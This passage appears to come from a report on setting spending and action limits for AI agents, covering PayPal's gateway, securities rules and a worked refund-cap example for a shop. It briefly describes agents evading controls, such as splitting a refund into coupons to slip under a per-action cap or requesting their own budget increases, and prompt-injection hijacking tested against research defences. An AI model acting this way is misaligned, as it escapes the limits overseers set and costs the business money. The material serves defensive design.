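*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, by PayPal staff, is the fullest account of how one company applies such limits. In September 2026 more than 12,000 developers used PayPal's gateway, which processed about 200 billion tokens a day across more than 100 models.

Each spending rule specifies whom it covers, which models it covers, a period, an amount and what happens at that amount. When a request arrives, the gateway calculates

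utilisation = the person's spending on the covered models in this period ÷ the amount in the rule

and a blocking rule takes effect at 1. (The paper's example adds a warning email at 0.9.) The block applies only to the covered models, so a developer who has used up the budget for an expensive model can keep working with a cheaper one. The paper uses placeholders for all the amounts, so it doesn't reveal how high PayPal's limits are.

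A rule can also pause a user for a fixed number of hours. The pause ends automatically and happens at most once per rule in each period, so an agent stuck in a loop would then resume and continue until it reached a blocking rule. Blocks also end automatically, at the start of the next day, week or month. This is reasonable for a developer who has overspent, but a faulty agent would start again, possibly at midnight when nobody is watching.

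The gateway stores spending by person and model, so a new rule also counts what a person spent earlier in the same period. If a manager introduces a $500 monthly cap on the 20th, the gateway will immediately block anyone who has already spent $600. To avoid blocking people unexpectedly, PayPal introduces rules in *shadow mode*, in which the gateway evaluates them and logs the result but blocks nobody. Administrators can set pilot groups to off, shadow or authoritative, and only authoritative mode blocks requests. If the software fails to evaluate a spending rule, the gateway refuses the request when it is enforcing limits and only logs the problem in shadow mode.

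A business unit's administrator can request a higher cap, and a central administrator has to approve the request unless the company allows automatic approval. Nobody can approve their own request, and some caps have a locked maximum. Users can also move themselves to a tier with a larger allowance if their past usage qualifies, though the promotion expires. This flexibility suits people better than agents, so if an agent works under a developer's login, the company should make sure the agent can't request a promotion.

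The personal budgets don't cover business applications that log in with their own credentials. A *workflow budget*, which caps one workflow's total spending across all its users, comes closer to what an agent needs. But the gateway only controls calls to models, so it couldn't stop a wrong refund. Work to extend it to autonomous agents and the tools they use is still in progress.

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* reports 99.999% availability, but not how many requests the spending rules blocked, how many of those were legitimate or how much money PayPal saved. In a benchmark with a simulated model provider, the gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds to a request. The benchmark covered steps such as logging in and choosing a model, and the delay in real use depends on which rules are switched on. The paper is good evidence that a large company can put one gateway in front of thousands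 of users, but not that the limits prevented losses.

### Comparing the platforms

| | When does it check? | Do pending actions count? | What can one limit cover? | Who can raise it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Before the agent gets a payment credential | Yes, from approval | All purchases under one mandate | The user, by approving a new mandate |
| Fireblocks | Before it signs a payment | Not specified for the hourly or daily total | A wallet, usually one per agent or team | Policy administrators, ideally two together |
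| Cloudflare | Before it forwards a request | No | All agents and providers behind one gateway | Anyone who can edit the gateway's settings |
| PayPal's gateway | Before it forwards a request | No | One person across all models, or one workflow across its users | Central administrators, and in some cases the user |

All four check the limit before the action, but the two gateways compare it with a total that leaves out requests in progress. This is usually tolerable for model calls but not for large payments.

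AP2 leaves the widest gap between a single limit and an agent's total spending, because each new mandate has its own budget. The agent also drafts the mandates, so a larger budget is blocked only if the user notices and rejects it. Citigroup's traders clicked through warnings that appeared too often, and a user who sees several approval screens a day may do the same. A virtual card with a monthly limit would cap total spending across the mandates that use it.

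### When a limit interrupts a task

Refusing an action doesn't undo earlier ones. Suppose a user gives an agent a $1,000 budget for a trip, and the agent buys a $600 flight before it looks for a hotel. If the cheapest room costs $450, the credential provider will refuse the charge, and the user will have a flight but no hotel. The agent should find out the price of the whole trip before it buys any part of it.

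A limit on running cost can also interrupt actions that involve customers' money. To handle a return, the shop's agent might cancel the order, pay the refund and then close the case, calling the model before each step. If the gateway refuses a call after the order is cancelled, the customer has neither the goods nor the money. If it refuses the call after the refund, the case stays open and the agent may try to pay again the next day, so the payment system needs to recognise the repeated request by its identifier.

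PayPal solved a similar problem for voice calls, which can last 30 minutes. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* explains that when PayPal updates a server, it stops sending new calls there and waits up to an hour for current calls to finish. PayPal reports making more than ten updates during live calls without dropping a call.

The shop can treat its computing budget the same way. If each refund case costs at most $0.30 in model calls and the agent handles up to 20 cases at once, finishing all the open cases could cost $6. With a budget of $50 a day, the agent should therefore stop accepting new cases once it has spent $44. Each case also needs its own hard limit of $0.30, or one case stuck in a loop could use up the money set aside for the others. PayPal's gateway includes the current utilisation in every response, and software around an agent could use a figure like this to decide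 when to stop accepting work.

This approach is wrong for a limit on harm. If a fault made the agent reach the daily refund cap, letting it finish 20 open cases could mean 20 more wrong refunds. Payments should stop immediately, and staff should get a list of the open cases showing which steps are complete. The list has to come from the order and payment systems, because an agent that has lost access to its model can't write one.

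## What financial rules require of those who set limits

The platforms enforce whatever limit a business enters, and they mostly let the business decide who sets it. Securities regulators have rules about who sets limits, because a broker's faulty software can harm other people in the market as well as the broker. These rules bind trading firms, not shops, but shops can still learn from them because regulators have spent about fifteen years asking firms who set each limit, why they chose that number, and who raised it later.

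### The American market access rule

The SEC (2010) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to comply from July 2011. The rule ended *naked access*, in which a broker let a customer send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier, with no check in between. The broker was legally responsible for these orders but might not know about them. Some brokers relied on the customer's assurance that it had its own controls.

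To explain the danger, the SEC described an imaginary algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice a malfunction, the algorithm has sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. This total is the value per action times the rate times the time to stop, the same formula that gave the loss bound for the refund agent with no cumulative cap. Here, though, the $720 million is the value of the orders, and at Knight Capital's loss rate of about 7%, the broker would lose around $50 million.

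The rule requires two kinds of limit:

- a preset cap on the total exposure of each customer and of the broker itself, with narrower caps for particular sectors or securities where appropriate;
- checks that reject orders with an unreasonable price or size, singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates.

Both must work automatically and block an order before it reaches the market.

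The rule contains no dollar amounts. The SEC expects a broker to look into each customer's business, finances and trading patterns, choose a limit, document the decision and adjust the limit when circumstances change.

One of the regulator's examples shows why a cap on value won't catch every mistaken order. A trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 enters 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a cap on value would allow both or block both, but a comparison with the current share price would catch the mistake. An agent that reorders inventory could swap the quantity and the unit price in the same way.

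### What the brokers objected to

The SEC received 47 comment letters. Nearly all supported the aim of the rule, but many disputed the details.

One commenter wanted brokers to count only completed trades and to block further orders once those trades exceeded the limit. The SEC refused, because a fast algorithm can build up a large exposure before the count catches up. Khan later found the same weakness in experiments on software that checks the cost of model calls after they are made. But some trading strategies send many orders that never lead to a trade, and counting each one in full would greatly overstate the exposure. The rule therefore lets a broker discount open orders if a reasonable model supports the discount and the broker keeps checking the model's accuracy. The discount is probably least reliable during a fault, since a model fitted to ordinary orders may not fit the orders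 that a broken program sends.

Another commenter wanted to set a customer's limit separately at each exchange. The SEC allowed this if the separate limits add up to the customer's total. A customer with a limit of $1 million and access to five exchanges could have $200,000 at each, but the broker couldn't raise the limit at one exchange just because the customer hadn't used the limit at another. A business whose agent pays through two providers with no shared running total can divide its cap between them in the same way.

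Brokers also worried that a check for duplicates would reject genuine orders, since a customer may send two identical orders on purpose. The SEC kept the check but told brokers to consider each customer's usual pattern when they set it. The shop's task is easier because its refund identifiers already expose duplicates.

The SEC applied the rule to all of a broker's orders, including those that pass through the broker's own systems, because software and people can make errors in any of them. Some firms had thought it should cover only naked access, where the risk was greatest. Knight's failure, which started in the firm's own router about a year after brokers had to comply, supports the SEC's decision.

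The rule gives the broker "direct and exclusive control" of its financial limits, which drew many objections. Some commenters said that exchanges could apply the same checks to everyone. Others said that sophisticated customers had good technology of their own, and one warned that the delay from independent checks could destroy the business model of some arrangements. The SEC replied that the broker is responsible for every order under its identifier, and that a customer that controlled its own limits would be policing itself. A broker may buy software from another company or use an exchange's tools, but only the broker may decide to change the settings, and the supplier must be independent of the customer. The broker must also check for itself that the tool works, even if the supplier is an exchange.

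An AI agent that drafts its own spending limits, as under AP2, is in much the same position as the customer here.

A broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule. Commenters called this costly and suggested that the chief risk officer or chief compliance officer sign instead. The SEC insisted on the chief executive or an equivalent officer because it wanted the most senior management to be responsible.

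### The European standard

The EU's counterpart is Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which the industry calls RTS 6. It applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm, and Britain kept it after leaving the EU. It is more specific than the American rule about the kinds of limit, though it also leaves the amounts to the firm. Article 15 requires four limits on orders before they go out:

- price collars, which block orders priced outside a set range;
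- a maximum order value, in money;
- a maximum order volume, in shares or other units;
- a maximum number of messages, which include new orders, changes and cancellations.

The same article requires a "repeated automated execution throttle", which counts how many times a trading strategy has run and, at a preset number, switches the system off rather than slowing it down. The system stays off until a designated member of staff switches it back on.

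Suppose the shop set such a limit at 200 refunds. On an ordinary day of 400 refunds, somebody would have to switch the agent back on about twice. But if the agent went wrong over a weekend, it could pay out at most $50,000, instead of the $120,000 that four daily caps would allow, because the allowance doesn't reset at midnight. Honest customers would also have to wait until Monday for their refunds once the agent had made 200.

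RTS 6 also requires a kill function, which lets a firm cancel all its unfilled orders at once. The shop's equivalent is freezing its refund queue.

A firm may still send an order that one of its checks has blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The firm's risk management function must verify the exception, and a designated person must authorise it.

### What supervisors have found since

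The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how ten firms that trade with their own money complied with RTS 6. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran the checks on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit couldn't leave the firm.

Firms did less well on ownership of the controls. Some had not clearly defined or documented who was responsible for them, and some compliance staff had a weak understanding of how they worked. Many firms kept a detailed inventory that named each algorithm's owner and authorized operators, and a few also listed its limits. Many also reviewed an established algorithm as thoroughly as a new one before using it in a new market. A shop that extends its refund agent from clothing to electronics should likewise reconsider the $250 cap.

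The FCA worked from the firms' own assessments, further data and meetings, and doesn't report testing any limits itself. In a later reply to a public request, *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA confirmed that it had used attestations with two firms to make sure they made progress. An attestation is a firm's formal statement that it has fixed a problem or will do so.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that oversees American brokers, found more problems with the limits themselves. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes firms whose limits didn't suit their business and firms that couldn't show why their limits were reasonable. Some lacked adequate procedures for approving changes during the day or for making sure that temporary increases ended. Others let an exchange or trading platform set the thresholds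 without their input. A shop could easily make the same mistake by leaving its payment provider's default limit in place.

FINRA doesn't say how many firms had each problem, so its list shows what can go wrong but not how often. It also lists practices it considers effective. When staff release an order that a soft limit has held, they write down why, and a supervisor separately reviews the reasons. Firms test whether their hard limits block orders. They also choose a second source of prices in case the first fails. A second source might have kept Citigroup's basket warning working.

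These rules and reviews reflect what regulators concluded from past failures and from inspecting firms, but they don't measure how much money limits save. The $720 million algorithm was hypothetical, and neither the FCA nor FINRA compares losses at firms with tight and loose limits. Rules also don't ensure that a firm's limits work, since Knight and Citigroup both failed while such rules were in force. American and European regulators have investigated many failures, and their considered judgement is that checks should come before the action. But they watch similar markets and study the same accidents, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

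### Payments beyond the agent's instructions

Securities rules don't cover an agent that pays an invoice or books a flight. If an agent making such a payment for a business or consumer exceeds its instructions, the type of payment determines who bears the loss in the United States, according to a legal alert on Mondaq, a website that carries law firms' articles.

| Payment | When it binds the customer | Main exception |
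|---|---|---|
| Electronic transfer from a consumer's account (Regulation E) | The consumer gave the agent the login or other credentials | The consumer had told the bank that the agent's permission was over |
| Consumer credit card (Regulation Z) | The agent had actual, implied or apparent authority | The consumer didn't accept the goods, or the seller didn't deliver them as agreed |
| Commercial payment order or wire transfer (Uniform Commercial Code, Article 4A) | The bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith | The bank breached that procedure |

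An agent has apparent authority when the customer's own conduct makes it reasonable for others to believe that the agent can act for the customer. According to Mondaq, this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. When a consumer successfully disputes a card purchase, the seller usually bears the loss, not the bank.

A limit that exists only in the agent's instructions gives a business little protection against its bank. Suppose a company gives its agent access to its bank account and tells it never to pay an invoice above $5,000, but the agent sends $50,000. If the bank followed the agreed procedure in good faith, the company is generally bound by the payment. But section 4A-202 of the code also requires the bank to follow a customer's written limits on which payment orders it accepts, unless they conflict with the customer's agreement with the bank. The company should therefore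 give the $5,000 limit to the bank in writing as well as to the agent.

The law on disputes between a user and the company that provides the agent is less settled. A court would have to consider what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Mondaq gives the example of an agent that books a flight with a one-hour connection, during which the passenger has to clear customs and check in the bags again. Such a booking can be useless even if it stays within every limit the user set.

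Card networks add duties through their own rules. Visa requires a company that provides agent payments to register with it, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. Mastercard has also issued rules or guidance. According to a Mondaq alert, a company that complies will probably avoid network fines, but its users can still claim that the agent exceeded its authority. The alert is a general guide and cites no court decisions, so a business with large sums at stake needs its own legal advice.

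### Official advice on AI agents

Financial and AI authorities have also begun to write about AI agents, mostly as advice. FINRA says that brokers "may wish to consider" how to restrict agents' actions, which creates no duty. But it also says that its rules and the securities laws apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. A broker whose AI agent sends orders to an exchange must therefore have the limits that the market access rule requires. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* reports that FINRA later asked brokers how they were approaching agents, so it may still be deciding what further guidance to give.

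Singapore's advice is more detailed. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and revised it in May. The framework advises organisations to limit the tools an agent can use, its freedom to choose its own steps, and what it can affect when it malfunctions. It recommends software-enforced restrictions over instructions in a prompt.

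The framework lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need a person's approval. Having a person approve every refund would defeat the purpose of the shop's agent, but the framework also describes requiring approval only for payments above a set amount. The organisation has to choose that amount itself.

IMDA also suggests measuring whether people still review requests properly. If staff almost never reject or change what an agent proposes, or if they respond very quickly, they may be approving requests without reading them. But a good agent would also have few requests rejected. The shop could test whether staff are reading requests by occasionally adding a deliberately wrong refund to the approval queue, provided the payment system can't pay it.

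Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance with the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The table separates the binding rules from the advice.

| Source | Force | What it says about limits |
|---|---|---|
| US market access rule | Binding on brokers with access to exchanges or similar trading systems | Preset caps on total exposure, and checks on each order |
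| RTS 6 | Binding on investment firms that trade by algorithm | Limits on price, value, volume and messages, and a count that stops the system |
| Visa's rules | Binding on registered providers of agent payments | Controls that match what the user delegated |
| FINRA on AI agents | Advice to brokers | Consider how to restrict agents' actions |
| Singapore's framework | Advice to any organisation that deploys agents | Limit tools, autonomy and area of impact |

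No source in the table obliges an ordinary shop to cap its agent's refunds.

### Who owns the number and who may change it

Under the market access rule, the firm that answers for the orders owns the limit, and its chief executive certifies the controls. The FCA also says that a firm's policies must name the individuals responsible for managing those controls. In the shop, that person would be the head of customer service.

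IMDA describes how the accounting firm PwC Singapore divides responsibility for an agent that drafts internal reports. One person owns the use of the agent and remains accountable for it, a risk team advises on controls, and a separate team builds and monitors the software. Under the same division, the shop's engineers would enter the $30,000 daily cap in the payment system but wouldn't choose the amount.

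The rules make it easier to tighten a limit than to loosen it. The SEC lets a broker's customer add stricter controls of its own but not loosen the broker's. An outside supplier may change a setting only when the broker tells it to in that particular case. IMDA advises that people shouldn't give an agent more authority than they have themselves, so a supervisor who can approve refunds up to $500 shouldn't be able to let the agent pay $1,000.

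A broker must keep a written description of its controls, a record of each annual review and the chief executive's certificates. The SEC also expects it to document how it chose each customer's limit. FINRA criticised firms whose annual review records didn't list the systems and thresholds they had looked at, since nobody could later tell what the review had covered. For purchases that an agent makes for a consumer, Mondaq advises recording what the consumer reviewed and authorised, when, and under what conditions, not just that they ticked a box.

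Temporary increases need the most careful records, because people easily forget to reverse them. Suppose the shop recalls a faulty kettle and wants to raise its daily cap from $30,000 to $50,000 for a week. The record should name who requested the increase and who approved it, give the expected number of returned kettles as the reason, and state the date the increase ends. Someone should then check that the old cap is back in force.

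## Choosing the limits with the owner of the process

Securities regulators leave the amounts to the firm, so somebody still has to decide whether the cap on a refund should be $250 or $100. The shop can work this out with a spreadsheet, a year of refund records and a few hours with the person who answers for the losses. The steps, in order, are:

1. Name the risk owner.
2. List what the agent can do and what each action can cost.
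3. Agree the largest loss the owner will accept in one event and in a year.
4. Measure the size and frequency of ordinary actions.
5. Estimate the time to stop, including nights and weekends.
6. Work out the limits.
7. Replay past data to count the legitimate actions that the limits would have blocked.
8. Agree who handles exceptions and who may raise a limit.
9. Set dates and events for a review.

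The owner should name the tolerable loss before anyone proposes a limit. Otherwise the discussion will be about whether $250 sounds reasonable.

### The owner, the actions and the tolerable loss

The process owner can approve limits only if the largest loss they allow is within the owner's authority. For example, a head of customer service who can write off up to $10,000 alone can accept the risk of losing that much in one event, but limits that allow a larger loss need the finance director's agreement.

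The list of actions should come from the permissions the agent holds in the shop's systems, because a description of its job leaves out actions it could take by mistake. The refund agent may also be able to grant store credit, cancel orders and email customers. For each action, someone writes down the most a single use can cost and whether the shop can reverse it. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a proposal for insuring agents, bases its loss estimates on the agent's behavior, where it works and how much its customers have at stake. The same mistake costs more at a jeweller's than at a sock shop, so each should set its own cap.

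"What is your risk tolerance?" is hard to answer. The owner can more easily say how large a loss would make them call the finance director on a Sunday. In this invented example, the answer is any loss above $10,000.

Insurance shouldn't raise that figure unless the insurer has confirmed the cover in writing. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), most of the risk from AI agents sits in existing cyber and liability policies whose insurers haven't priced it.

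The owner also sets a figure for yearly losses from faults, say $40,000. If each fault loses no more than $10,000, it would take at least five to exceed that figure. If faults occur independently and average two a year, five or more happen in about one year in twenty. Routine errors need a separate figure. If 1% of refunds are wrong at $45 each, they cost $65,700 a year, and none of the caps considered here would change that total much.

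### Ordinary trade and the time to stop

The shop next measures the refunds that the agent, or the staff who did the job before it, usually paid. It has to look beyond averages because limits act on the largest refunds and the busiest hours. Suppose 92% of refunds are $100 or less, 7.5% are between $100 and $250, and 0.5% are larger. A month of records is barely enough to establish the last figure, because only about 60 of the month's 12,000 refunds exceed $250, and by chance that count could easily be 45 or 75. A full year is better, and it also includes the rush of returns after Christmas.

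To estimate the time to stop, the shop should hold a drill instead of asking staff to guess. It sends a burst of fake refunds through a test copy of the payment system and times how long someone takes to see the alert, decide that the agent is at fault and stop the payments, including any queued ones. If this takes 25 minutes on a weekday, the shop plans for 30, since the duty manager may be at lunch.

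Nobody works at this shop at weekends or between eight in the evening and eight in the morning. The time to stop can therefore reach 60 hours, from Friday evening to Monday morning, and the daily caps allow a loss of up to $120,000 in that time. The owner could pay someone to be on call, but in this example chooses to hold refunds instead. Outside working hours the agent can approve refunds, but no money leaves until a member of staff has checked the total and released the batch. Some customers wait until Monday, on top of the days a card refund normally takes. A member of staff must trigger the release, because an automatic release at eight on Monday would pay out any faulty refunds from the weekend before anyone had checked the total.

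### Comparing a $250 cap with a $100 cap

Let *n* be the number of refunds in a day, *p* the share above the cap, which go to a person, and *m* the cost of each review. Let *f* be the number of faults in a year and *L* the loss in each. Then

daily cost = *npm* + *fL*/365

A review costs $6 in staff time. The shop guesses that there will be two faults a year and that someone will stop each one after 30 minutes. With the original burst allowance of 20, a faulty agent makes 50 refunds in that time, so *L* is 50 times the cap.

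| | $250 cap | $100 cap |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds that staff review in a day | 2 | 32 |
| Cost of reviews per day | $12 | $192 |
| Loss in one fault | $12,500 | $5,000 |
| Expected loss per day | $68 | $27 |
| Total per day | $80 | $219 |

The lower cap costs an extra $180 a day in staff time and saves $41 a day in losses. Reviews also catch some ordinary mistakes, but not enough to make up the difference. If 1% of the 30 extra refunds reviewed each day are wrong, at $150 each, and staff catch them all, the lower cap saves another $45 a day.

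The answer does change if the guesses are far enough out:

| Faults per year | Cost of a review | Time to stop | Daily cost with $250 cap | Daily cost with $100 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $6 | 30 minutes | $80 | $219 |
| 10 | $6 | 30 minutes | $354 | $329 |
| 2 | $1 | 30 minutes | $70 | $59 |
| 2 | $6 | 2 hours | $176 | $269 |

With the other inputs unchanged, the $100 cap becomes cheaper at about nine faults a year, or when a review costs less than about $1.37. A shop whose agent fails once a month should therefore choose the lower cap or, preferably, find out why the agent keeps failing.

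### Fitting the limits to the tolerance

The $250 cap is cheaper, but one fault could cost $12,500 and the owner accepts only $10,000. The $100 cap would bring the loss within that limit for $139 a day, but so would a small reduction in the burst allowance, the hourly rate or the time to stop.

| Change | Faulty refunds in the time to stop | Loss | What the shop gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 at $250 | $12,500 | Nothing |
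| Burst allowance of 10 | 40 at $250 | $10,000 | Some refunds wait a few minutes at busy times |
| Cap of $200 | 50 at $200 | $10,000 | $24 a day, if 1.5% of refunds exceed $200 |
| Rate of 40 an hour | 40 at $250 | $10,000 | Queues when one busy hour follows another |
| Stop within 20 minutes | 40 at $250 | $10,000 | Staff must always react faster |

Halving the burst allowance is probably the best choice. It keeps the $250 cap and reduces the expected daily cost from $80 to $67.

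This leaves no slack, and every extra minute before someone stops the agent costs $250. If nobody notices, the loss grows to the daily cap of $30,000. The shop could add a second cumulative cap that halts the agent once its refunds in any two hours reach $10,000. Ordinary refunds come to about $5,400 in the two busiest hours, so this cap should rarely trip without a fault. The second cap would meet the tolerance even with the old burst allowance of 20, but staff would then have at most 20 minutes instead of 30 before it halted the agent for every customer.

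Averages are right for comparing the yearly cost of two caps, because the owner pays the total over good and bad years. The tolerance applies to each event separately, so it has to be checked against the worst case. Nine faults that cost $1,000 each and one that costs $31,000 average $4,000, which is within the tolerance, but the large one is three times what the owner agreed to. The expected losses above are too high because they assume that every faulty refund reaches the cap. If real faults cost half as much, the $250 cap would have a larger advantage.

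### Replaying last year's refunds

Before switching the limits on, the shop runs last year's 146,000 refunds through them in a simulation that issues no payments. The simulation counts the refunds that each limit would have stopped or delayed, and someone reads a sample to check that they were legitimate. Suppose the burst allowance of 10 delays about 900 refunds, nearly all by less than ten minutes, and the daily cap stops refunds on three days after Christmas. The owner can accept the delays and plan a higher daily cap for that week, with an end date. The shop can also simulate a fault to confirm that the loss stays at $10,000.

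Limits look better than they are when a shop tests them on the same records it used to choose them. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), a system that sets limits from agents' past runs, avoids this by calculating thresholds from four fifths of the tasks and testing them on the rest, five times over. A shop with a Christmas rush should set its limits using one year's records and test them on the next year's, so that the test includes a rush that wasn't used to set them. Even then, testing on old records can't show how customers would have reacted to the limits. For example, someone whose refund is late may ask again, which adds to the queue.

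### Starting low with a new agent

The guess of two faults a year is the weakest input, because a new agent has no track record. By the rule for zero failures that Uchibeke used, three months without a fault are still consistent with 12 faults a year, a rate at which the $100 cap would be cheaper. The shop needs just over four months without a fault to rule out every rate high enough to make that cap cheaper.

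This is an argument for starting at $100 and raising the cap later. If the guess of two faults is right, four months at the $100 cap cost about $17,000, which is a lot for a small shop. But if the new agent would fail 20 times a year, the lower cap saves about $230 a day. Over the four months, staff would also review about 3,700 refunds between $100 and $250 and learn how many the agent got wrong. The owner can spend less by starting with one month at $100 and then checking a sample of the refunds in that range.

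Staff also notice a limit that is too low sooner than one that is too high. In Mohammadi's simulation of purchasing agents, charging each order at four times the proper figure let through only 5% of what the agents wanted to spend, and staff would notice such a shortfall within a day.

The shop should write down in advance the conditions for raising the cap, for example 1,000 reviewed refunds with no more than five wrong. Otherwise it may raise the cap because everyone is tired of reviewing refunds.

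*Underwriting the Agent Economy* doubts that a similar approach can work for insurers. They usually offer limited cover at first and expand it as they collect data on losses. But the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months, so the insurers' risk models will always lag behind. This objection is weaker for the shop, which can keep one version of its agent and doesn't have to price the risk of everyone else's. But one model's record of good refunds is weak evidence about its replacement, so when the shop changes the model, it should lower the cap until the new one has its own record.

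### Blocked work and routine overrides

Tight limits can block useful work, and people may then override them out of habit. At a $100 cap, staff see 32 requests a day. If nearly all are correct, staff will soon approve them without reading. A ten-second approval costs the shop very little, but it is unlikely to stop a bad refund. The lower cap came out cheaper with reviews at $1 each, but it saves money only if those reviews still catch bad refunds.

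The complaint is fair when a limit blocks many ordinary transactions, but much weaker when few ordinary transactions reach it. The $250 cap affects one refund in 200. In Mohammadi's simulation, halving the company's shared limit still let 93% of routine orders through, while doubling it led to losses above the company's tolerance in 33% of runs. Mohammadi warns that a business can't just set its limit on estimated losses equal to its tolerance, but the shop counts the full amount of each refund, not an estimated loss.

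When staff approve almost everything that a limit stops, the owner can have someone else recheck a sample of the approvals. If the approvals were right, the owner should raise the limit. Unlike a routine override, the new limit still stops a fault.

### Exceptions, increases and reviews

In the example, two refunds a day exceed $250, and a named member of staff decides whether to approve each one. Approved refunds should come out of a separate daily allowance, as in Mohammadi's design, so that they don't use up the agent's $30,000 and the owner can see how much they add. An allowance of $2,000 would cover several of these refunds.

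The head of customer service may raise a limit as long as the worst case for one event stays within $10,000. Above that, the finance director has to agree. Anyone on duty may lower a limit or stop the agent without asking, because an unnecessary stop delays refunds by a few hours, while a late one costs $250 a minute.

The shop repeats the drill and the replay every three months, after any fault, and whenever it changes the model, the agent's permissions, the returns policy, the range of goods or the staff's hours. Without set dates, a limit can easily remain after the reasons for it no longer apply, as when Citigroup left a loosened price control in place for two years.

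### Deriving limits from documents, logs and prices

The owner has to answer many questions in this procedure. Some researchers try to get the numbers from a firm's existing records.

Muruaga takes an agent's ceiling on damage from the firm's business-impact analysis, a document that estimates how much harm the failure of each process would do. The damage scores are weighted sums:

score = 0.4 × reach + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

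Each factor runs from 0 to 1, and a firm can change the weights. An email to an outsider scores 0.78, largely because nobody can recall it, and a shared team document scores 0.40. When one agent hands work to another, the ceiling falls by default to 70% of its previous value. An agent with a ceiling of 0.9 could send one email to an outsider, but its sub-agent would have a ceiling of 0.63, which is too low to send any.

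The scores are useful for actions that have no price. But Muruaga gives no formula for deriving a ceiling from the impact analysis, so someone still has to choose the 0.9. The advice on approvals leaves a similar choice. The advice is to set a threshold that sends fewer than 15% of actions to a person and lets fewer than 1% run without an approval they needed. For the shop, 15% would be 60 reviews a day, at a cost of $360. Both the $250 cap and the $100 cap would lead to far fewer reviews.

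Muruaga tested the wider system, which also restricts combinations of actions, on 3,154 cases. On one benchmark, attempts to steal data had succeeded 75 to 100% of the time, and the system stopped them all. The agents' success at their proper tasks fell by 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points, depending on the setting. These results are evidence about the restrictions on actions, but they don't show whether a ceiling of 0.9 matches a loss the firm can bear.

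*RATION*, which Du and colleagues developed at the AI company Perplexity and two American universities, combines limits the user states with limits based on past data. Before a task starts, a language model extracts hard limits from the user's request, such as at most $200 per transfer or three emails in total. Soft thresholds, based on harmless past runs of similar tasks, cover the total number of tool calls, the number that change data or contact an outsider, and the tokens used. Each threshold is the 95th percentile, which about one past run in twenty exceeded. When an agent would cross a threshold, the software holds the action, tells the agent to reconsider and raises the threshold by half.

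This kind of soft threshold doesn't limit losses. An agent that starts with a threshold of 10 changes and ignores six warnings can make more than 110 changes. If the shop set its daily cap at the 95th percentile, ordinary trade would exceed it on about 18 days a year, which is acceptable for a warning but not for a hard stop. The method also needs at least 20 past runs, because with fewer the threshold is the highest value so far, and one unusual run can set it.

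Du and colleagues tested *RATION* on four benchmarks in which hidden instructions try to hijack an agent. On the hardest, it lowered the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5%, and the agent still completed almost as many tasks when there were no attacks. In that benchmark's customer-service tasks, which include refunds, the rate fell from 40.6% to 4.0%. On the other three benchmarks, the rate with *RATION* was at most 1.4%.

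Most of the protection came from the limits users had stated. On one benchmark, these alone reduced successful attacks from 53.7% to 9.1%. A list of permitted tools brought the figure to 5.9% and the soft thresholds to 1.4%, but the thresholds also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%. Security was about the same whether the thresholds were set at the 80th percentile or at the highest past value. Du and colleagues measured attacks on their own system, not money lost, but their results suggest that it is worth asking the owner what the limits should be.

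*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) prices each action as an insurer would. The software compares the action with a safe alternative, such as drafting a refund for a person to approve. It estimates how much more the action could lose, adds a margin and deducts the result from a reserve budget. If too little remains, the agent has to take the safe alternative.

Chen tried this on five simulated customer-service cases, including a routine return and a suspected fraud. The losses include a penalty for wrongly refusing a customer. In the table, the agent's freedom is the share of actions it could carry out itself, weighted by their importance.

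| Control | Agent's freedom | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $302 |
| Fixed cap on each action | 75% | $287 |
| Reserve budget of 100 | 20% | $13 |
| Reserve budget of 200 | 40% | $42 |
| Reserve budget of 400 | 63% | $52 |
| Reserve budget of 700 | 77% | $147 |
| Reserve budget of 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

A budget of 700 allowed about the same freedom as the fixed cap and halved the loss. This result is promising, but five invented cases can't show how large the advantage would be in a real shop, and Chen doesn't claim they can.

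An owner also can't use the table to choose a budget. Chen included the penalty for wrong refusals so that blocking everything wouldn't look best, yet the tightest budget still has the lowest loss. Chen's list of costs leaves out staff time, which was the largest cost in the shop's comparison of the two caps.

Chen also shows how an agent can get around a cap on single actions by issuing ten $50 coupons instead of a $500 refund. The remedy is to add up what each customer receives over a period and reserve 1.5 times the amount above $50, so the coupons and the refund both require a $675 reserve. The shop would still need its daily cap, because each customer has a separate total. Under this formula, an agent that wrongly paid $50 to each of a thousand customers would reserve nothing.

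Setting a reserve for each action takes far more data than a new agent can supply. Chen's method guarantees, with a chosen probability, that total losses stay within the total reserved. For 95% confidence over a day of 400 refunds, with the risk divided equally among them, each reserve can have at most a 1 in 8,000 chance of being too low. To check that, the shop would need tens of thousands of refunds with known outcomes.

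In another of Chen's tests, agents cleaned up a database. With a budget of 6,250, none irreversibly deleted anything. At 6,500, 53% did, and the average loss rose from $227 to $947, because the budget was now just large enough to cover the worst action. Before raising a limit even slightly, the owner should therefore check which new actions the higher limit would allow.
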